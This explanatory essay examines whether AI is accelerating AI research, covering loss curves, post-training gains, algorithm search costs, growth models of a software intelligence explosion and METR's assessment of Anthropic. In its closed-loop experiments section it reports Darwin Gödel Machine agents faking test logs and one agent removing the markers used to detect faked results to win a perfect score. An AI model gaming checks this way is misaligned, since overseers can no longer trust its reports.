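Companies usually keep data on their training progress private, but OpenAI's chief scientist published some in November 2026. OpenAI had measured pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, on some of its own code, which it had kept out of training. This loss is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words or symbols that actually come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use this kind of measure to agree on limits for AI development.

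overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". If these are natural logarithms per token, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further drop in loss takes a larger increase in computation than the one before.

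AI help with research is only one possible cause of the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, the earlier trend was unusually slow and the later one was partly catch-up. We can't tell from the loss curve which explanation is right, because loss falls with more computation as well as with better methods.

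The shape of the curve could also be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays this concern from the researcher Toby Ord and notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that this mattered little for open models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

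Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the curves fall but not their levels.

### What post-training has added

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a company does to a model after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists four OpenAI models whose capabilities differ far more than their losses suggest. AECI is Anthropic's index of a model's overall capability.

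| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They score much higher than GPT-4o, though their loss is almost the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

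Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models to estimate how much post-training contributes to the progress of open models. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. About half of the progress (52%, uncertainty range 35–75%) therefore seems to come from something other than lower loss. The share may differ for the leading companies' closed models.

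The shift to reinforcement learning can also look like a general acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and asks whether Anthropic's speedup was the same change arriving later. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) instead interprets METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that AI systems are now speeding up AI research.

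Post-training can raise a model's score without making it more efficient. Suppose a model solves 50% of problems using 1,000 tokens each, and a version that reasons longer solves 75% using 10,000. The number of tokens used per solved problem rises from 2,000 to 13,333. The longer reasoning is worthwhile for problems the first version can't solve, but it uses more tokens on the others.

Nobody knows how much further post-training or learning gains can go, since neither has a ceiling like a chip's peak speed.

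### What it costs to test an idea

An evaluator can time a kernel in seconds and compare its output with a known answer. A learning gain is harder to test because somebody has to train a model. Suppose a GPU performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, training uses 40% of that, and a GPU-hour costs $2:

| Operations in the training run | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.7 | $1.40 |
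| 10^20 | 69 | $140 |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $14,000 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million |

Testing 1,000 ideas costs about $140,000 at 10^20 operations each and $14 billion at 10^25. A company can spend less by testing in stages. Trying all 1,000 at 10^20, the best 20 at 10^22 and the best two at 10^24 costs about $3.2 million.

The savings can still justify the search. An idea that cuts the cost of a $14 million training run by 1% saves $140,000 per run. If the idea has a one-in-ten chance of working at full scale, the expected saving is $14,000 per run.

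Post-training ideas vary more in how much they cost to test. To test a new prompt or tool, a developer can run the finished model on a set of problems. Running 500 problems at 20,000 tokens each costs $100 if the price is $10 per million tokens. A new reinforcement-learning method requires further training, and it may work only on models that are already fairly capable. Forethought notes that such training needs some initial successes to reinforce, and that the performance of small models levels off much lower than that of large ones. A developer who saves money by testing on a small model could therefore reject a method that works well on a large one.

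### What automated search has found so far

One of the best public tests of learning gains is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The best entries take less than two minutes on one server with eight GPUs. Contestants improve both the kernels and the training method, so their progress includes both execution and learning gains. By some measures, training has become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2.

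In July 2026, METR (2026) published results from AI agents that tried to improve on a March record of 85.56 seconds. It compared the agents with people by cost. Interviews with two frequent contestants suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400, for each 1% improvement. METR then looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money.

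After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. People needed roughly $2,500 to shorten training by 1%, so the best agent kept up with them until it had shortened training by about 1.2%. Beyond that, people would have achieved more for the money. METR suggests that agents quickly find the kinds of improvement they are good at and then run out of them.

Some of the seeming progress was noise, because training times vary from run to run. Apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR timed their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged that only about 70% of the changes from even the best models were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of the models' runs, so cheaper language models alone would not have made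 the search much cheaper.

Stronger models have come out since July, so these horizons are probably out of date. METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might have done better than either people or agents alone.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a broader search, in which AI agents read earlier research, proposed changes, ran experiments and analyzed the results. It reports gains in three areas:

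- The agents found 105 new designs for linear attention, a cheaper form of attention. The best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, an established design.
- Their method for cleaning pretraining data raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points.
- Their reinforcement-learning methods beat a standard one, GRPO, by up to 12.5 points on a set of math contest problems.

These results show that automated search can find gains in learning and post-training as well as faster kernels. The best of 105 designs probably owes part of its lead to luck, and 12.5 points is the best result from several tests. The experiments used much smaller models than the leading companies train, and a difference in benchmark points doesn't measure how much computation a company would save.

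### Do small-scale finds survive at large scale?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from methods that people invented, and the results are mixed. One success is the optimizer Muon, which its inventors developed for the NanoGPT speedrun, where the model is far smaller than any leading one. METR reports that Muon has since become widely used. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a version called MuonClip, which added a step that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Muon worked at large scale, but it needed a correction that someone who had tested it only on small models might not have thought of.

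Filtering training data is a less encouraging case. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps when computation is scarce but becomes less useful as computation increases. With enough computation, not filtering at all worked best. A search that tested data filters only on small models would therefore recommend some filters that make large models worse.

A search that tests only at small scale can also miss methods that help mainly at large scale. Davidson gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts has a gain of only 1.1x at 10^20 operations but 4x at 10^25. If a data filter gave 1.3x at 10^20 and no gain at 10^25, a search that tested only at 10^20 would choose the filter over mixture-of-experts.

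Testing at several small sizes can prevent this. If the gain from mixture-of-experts grows by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in computation, it would be 0.66x at 10^18, 0.85x at 10^19 and 1.1x at 10^20. The new method is worse at the two smaller sizes, but the trend predicts a gain of 4x at 10^25. The two smaller tests together need only 11% as much computation as the largest. But small errors in the growth factor compound over such a long extrapolation. With a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.3, the predicted gain would be 2.7x.

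Larger experiments make the best ideas easier to recognize. Forethought points out that even a badly programmed Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage is so large at today's scale. A company with more computing power can therefore find such ideas with less skill. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would make new methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

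It is much less clear how often AI-found training methods still work at full scale. Companies rarely publish the methods behind their leading models, so outsiders can't count how many came from an automated search or how many candidates failed.

### Is Strassen's method a fair guide to AI progress?

One view is that the record of matrix multiplication is weak evidence about AI progress. Better kernels can make training perhaps 2.5 times as fast, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 21,400-fold gain to better learning. Training methods have far more room for improvement because they can produce a completely different model, as long as it is at least as good, whereas a new method for multiplying matrices must give the same answer as before, up to rounding. OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 does not limit how efficiently a model can learn.

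The other view is that learning gains shrink in practical use for the same reasons. Separate improvements can overlap, as in the modernized Transformer, which gained 1.3x instead of the expected 3.5x. Noise can look like progress, as it did for two of METR's agents. Improvements may also depend on the test conditions. The one Epoch AI measure that showed no acceleration was a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

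The large historical gains are good evidence of how much room for improvement there is, and Strassen's method is a poor guide to that. The record of kernels and Strassen-type methods seems more relevant to estimating what share of promising small-scale results will save money in a leading model, because the tests behind both have similar weaknesses. A forecaster can reasonably expect large total gains from learning and post-training while heavily discounting any single announcement.

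How large the total is may depend on whether computing power keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A tenfold to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Then doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400.

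The same paper suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected training runs to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they could look for methods that suit a fixed amount of computation, so the 1.9-fold yearly gain at constant scale may understate what they would find. An automated search could easily switch to looking for such methods too, since its small experiments would then be closer in size to the training runs it was trying to improve.

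## Can savings from algorithm search compound into self-improvement?

More efficient AI can help find the next improvement, so small savings might build up into rapid progress. That depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much AI researchers can achieve without more computing power. Published estimates fall on both sides of the level at which progress would keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. So far, that finding fits either a lasting acceleration or a one-time jump.

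### Seventy rounds of 1%

AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If each round of search saved another 1%, training would take 0.99^n of its original time after n rounds. Training time would halve after about 70 rounds, or 17 years at three months per round.

Savings usually shrink as engineers use up the easiest ones. If the first saving is 1%, the total after any number of rounds stays below these limits:

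| Each saving, compared with the last | Limit on the total saving |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 2% |
| 10% smaller | 9.5% |
| 1% smaller | 63% |

But the rounds may also get shorter. Suppose the savings stay at 1%, and each round takes 1% less time than the last because training is faster. The first doubling of efficiency then takes 12.5 years, the second about six and the third about three. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after 25 years. No real system could do that, but even 1% savings can lead to explosive growth if they don't shrink and each round speeds up the next.

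### When does progress accelerate?

Economists use a growth model to describe the contest between faster research and harder problems:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work.
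- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once A has doubled.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

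In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. With r = 0.5, 1% more research eventually makes software about 0.5% more efficient. If AI does the research, an initial 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. With r = 0.9, the total is 10%. With r above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

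Eth and Davidson give the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. In the model, efficiency then grows without limit within eight months. They call this kind of acceleration on a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion.

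With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first one takes a month, the model gives:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 8-fold gain in the first year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46-fold gain in the first year |
| 1 | 1 | 4,096-fold gain in the first year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Unlimited growth within about 9 months |
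| 3 | 0.63 | Unlimited growth within about 3 months |

In reality, r would fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. A lower λ makes r matter less. With λ = 0.5 and r = 3, for example, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last instead of 0.63.

Progress can also be very fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at the rate they estimated for 2025, and the second year would bring 1.5 years' worth. The eventual slowdown might matter little to a government that had only one year to react.

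### What is the value of r?

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both measured in doublings per year. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past growth rates, before AI does all the research.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of software and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later forecast by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table above, that range runs from an eightfold gain in a year to an explosion within three months.

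The result depends heavily on which measure of efficiency a forecaster chooses and what counts as research effort. We calculate r from the efficiency estimates of Ho and colleagues (sixfold a year) and Gundlach and colleagues (the rest), assuming that the number of researchers grows by 50% a year. The last column also counts computing power for experiments, which we assume grows fourfold a year and matters as much as the number of researchers.

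| Measure of progress | Growth in efficiency per year | r, counting only researchers | r, counting researchers and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training and post-training methods | 6-fold | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Pretraining, as training runs grew | 3.5-fold | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Pretraining, at a constant small scale | 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| The same, without the Transformer | 12% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A software intelligence explosion happens on a fixed stock of chips, so training runs could not keep growing as they have since 2017. The figures at constant scale are therefore more relevant, and they imply that r is below 1 when we count computing as an input. But these figures may be too low, because they come from a period when researchers were looking for methods that suited ever larger runs.

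*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. It still finds some evidence that r is above 1, but considers that evidence highly uncertain. It proposes experiments to measure the returns. Labor and computing grew together in the historical records, so further analysis of the same records cannot separate their effects. One commenter would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of training data.

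### Could a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. In a simple model that gives labor (L) and computing for experiments (C) equal weight, research effort is

E = L^0.5 × C^0.5

With a fixed C, ten times as much labor produces only 3.2 times as much research. If AI supplies the labor, E rises in proportion to the square root of A instead of A. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 would no longer be enough, but 3 would.

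Epoch AI's researchers have often stressed this bottleneck, and the limit could be tighter than the square-root model suggests. If labor and computing are poor substitutes, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do while they wait for results. A standard extension of the model measures how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computing stays fixed, it gives:

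| Substitution between labor and computing | Research with 10 times the labor | Research with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| Moderate (σ = 1, the square-root model) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| Difficult (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

In the last case, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies. Labor and computing were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but hardly substitutes in another that allowed for the growing size of leading models.

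Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality. Both L and C then effectively rise with A, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality, but not if they have to test ideas at the largest scale, because a training run of 10^25 operations still takes 10^25 operations after an algorithm improves. This is a serious problem because some methods, such as mixture-of-experts, help mainly at large scale. So the dispute over chips is partly about how well small experiments predict large ones.

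Training time is another constraint. If a new model takes three months to train, AI researchers can use only four new generations a year, no matter how quickly they come up with ideas. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. Companies can also improve an existing model's tools and instructions without retraining it.

Faster kernels ease the shortage of chips, but the benefit is limited. If perfect kernels let a company run 2.5 times as many experiments, the square-root model gives 1.6 times as much research. With r = 1.2, software would eventually be about 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been otherwise. If efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, that is a lead of about five months. The lead would keep growing only if AI turned those gains into further research.

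### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models himself, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but doubts that the loop will feed on itself. He gives three reasons:

- Automated research works best on one measurable goal, such as a lower test loss. A leading model has to do well on many goals at once, and Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Similar AI copies also tend to propose similar ideas.
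- People can direct only so many agents. A researcher who now uses three or four might manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- Companies have to decide who gets scarce chips, and their leaders will keep making those decisions.

The second reason is a version of Amdahl's law. If a researcher needs 15 minutes to set and check each task, an eight-hour day allows 32 tasks, no matter how quickly the agents work. A researcher directing 300 agents would have 96 seconds a day for each. AI managers could take over some of this work, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem.

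In terms of the growth model, Lambert expects a low λ, because agents repeat one another's work, and a high β, because complex systems become harder to improve. He also points out that better infrastructure speeds up researchers' experiments by a fixed amount. A faster kernel fits this description.

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential". On an index such as Anthropic's AECI, multiplying training computation by a fixed factor adds roughly a fixed number of points, so a straight line already means exponential growth in efficiency or computing. Lambert therefore disagrees with Eth and Davidson about whether that line will keep bending upward.

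Lambert's essay dates from March 2026, before METR studied Anthropic. A twofold acceleration is more than we would expect from his argument, but it doesn't refute the claim that the gains will level off, because he also predicted a year of rapid progress while companies automated the easiest parts of their work.

### Experiments with closed loops

A few research groups have built small systems in which an AI program improves itself. These experiments can test whether a better program makes better improvements.

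Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia developed a programming agent that rewrites its own code, described in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The agent changes the software around its language model, such as its tools for editing files, but not the model itself. The search works much like AlphaEvolve's, except that an earlier agent produces each new version by changing its own code. An archive holds the working versions, including some that score worse than their parents.

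On SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real problems in published software, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools, a step that checks each fix, and a method that generates several solutions and picks the best.

The most important comparison for our question is with a control in which the original agent made all the changes. If better agents were no better at improving agents, the control should have performed about as well as the full system. It did far worse, which is evidence that the gains fed back into the search. A second control, which always built on the latest version instead of an archive, also did worse.

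The improvements carried over to other language models and programming languages, so they were not specific to a single test. An agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3-mini, and changes selected on Python tasks helped with Rust, C++ and Go.

However, the system improved only the software around a fixed model, and better tools may help only up to a point. Newer language models have since passed 50% on SWE-bench with quite simple tools. To improve every part of itself, the system would also have to train a better model, which costs much more to test.

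The experiment also had the usual problems with evaluators. Some agents faked logs of tests they had not run, then relied on those logs. When the researchers rewarded agents for not inventing such results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them.

Noisy scores can stall a loop that depends on small gains, even if the evaluator is unbiased. If an agent solves half of 500 tasks, its score varies by chance by about 2.2 percentage points from one set of tasks to another, so a search that tests each version on a fresh set can't reliably detect a 1-point improvement. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tasks. Reusing the same tasks reduces the noise, but the agent may become specialized in them.

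Another limit is that a fixed test can't guide an agent any further once the agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a July 2026 attempt to deal with this. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluator improves along with the agent. The researchers keep the evaluator fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. At the end of a phase, a new evaluator can replace it if the new one does better on examples with known answers. The system then discards the old scores.

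The researchers tried this on writing scientific papers and on olympiad-style math proofs. A panel of AI judges accepted papers from the improved writers 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as those from earlier self-improving agents. AI graders improved in the same way were 9% more accurate against known answers. In another test, a mixture of a cheap open model and GPT-5.5 reviewed papers nearly as well as GPT-5.5 and cut the search's token cost to about a thirteenth.

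The grading result is the stronger evidence, because the acceptance rates show only what other AI systems preferred. The method still needs trusted examples, and if people have to supply harder ones as the agents improve, the loop will again depend on human work. The researchers call the work preliminary and say that only longer searches can show how far it will scale.

Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* argues that self-improvement doesn't need the largest computing clusters, and the company has set up a laboratory in Tokyo to pursue the idea. Its main evidence is that some searches need very few trials. Sakana's ShinkaEvolve used only 150 program samples on some optimization problems. It also found a new way to balance the work within mixture-of-experts models. Another Sakana agent finished first against 804 people in a programming contest.

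These results suggest that better search can partly replace computing power. They don't show that the savings continue when each trial requires training a large model. If each trial cost $1.4 million, even 150 trials would cost $210 million. Sakana also admits that some self-modifications passed benchmarks and then failed in deployment.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures: this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power.

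Claude's share of the work doesn't by itself determine how much faster research gets. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with the work that people lead. If that help made the other 74% three times as fast, research labor as a whole would be about four times as productive. If Claude's share were 95%, people could concentrate on the other 5%, and by the same calculation research could be 20 times as fast even if AI gave them no help with that part.

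METR's assessment of Anthropic looked at the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then:

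| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index (AECI) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

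Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public estimates also mainly cover tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning has helped most.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator, using figures in the private version of Anthropic's document. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agrees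 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The acceleration surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up research labor by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow because of both better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
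2. Software research needs both labor and computing for experiments. In the square-root model, labor has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speedup, which fits this estimate. But people often overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the calculation depends on the square-root model. If labor is a poor substitute for computing (σ = 0.5), no amount of labor could make software improve more than twice as fast. METR's finding is therefore evidence against a bottleneck that tight, unless Anthropic also expanded its computing for experiments unusually quickly.

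Algorithm search is only one part of this labor. AI also writes ordinary code, runs experiments and fixes problems, and the public figures don't separate these uses. METR's results therefore show that AI as a whole is speeding up research, but not how much of the gain comes from newly discovered algorithms.

### Which research tasks are still hard for AI?

On November 20, METR also published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the time horizons of individual models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would bring the horizon to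 about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The models did worse where the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Lambert's point that success on a single measurable goal doesn't carry over to all of research.

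Claude's judgment also shows signs of improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on difficult points in real research projects where a researcher had to decide what to do next. Claude's judgment matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, so a more useful test would compare how the projects turned out under each choice.

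### What should happen next if each side is right?

If Eth and Davidson are right that r is probably above 1, the speedup that METR estimates at about 2 should keep rising as AI does more of the research, even if computing power grows no faster than before. At twice the old pace, what used to be two years of progress takes 12 months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next takes 6 months, then 3, and progress grows without limit within two years. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within one year. Both calculations extrapolate far from a single observed doubling.

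If computing power is the bottleneck, Claude's share of the work could rise toward 100% while the pace of progress levels off, perhaps at two or three times the old rate. Progress would then depend on the number of chips available for experiments, and companies would devote more of their chips to research. Anthropic's proposed measure of how companies divide their computing power would help outsiders check this.

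Lambert's view also implies that the pace will level off, but for a different reason. Claude's share of the work should rise quickly in engineering and well-defined experiments, then more slowly as the remaining work requires more judgment. More chips alone would not restore the acceleration. METR's time horizons could keep growing while performance on its judgment tasks improved much less.

If Sakana is right that self-improvement works with modest computing power, laboratories with far fewer chips should also speed up, and their small-scale discoveries should keep working in larger models. If only the companies with the largest clusters accelerate, that would count against Sakana's position.

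Claude's share alone can't show which of these views is right, because a rising share is consistent with all of them. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would reach half in February 2027, while the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow would pass half by November 2026. The more informative figure is how much progress speeds up with each further increase in that share.
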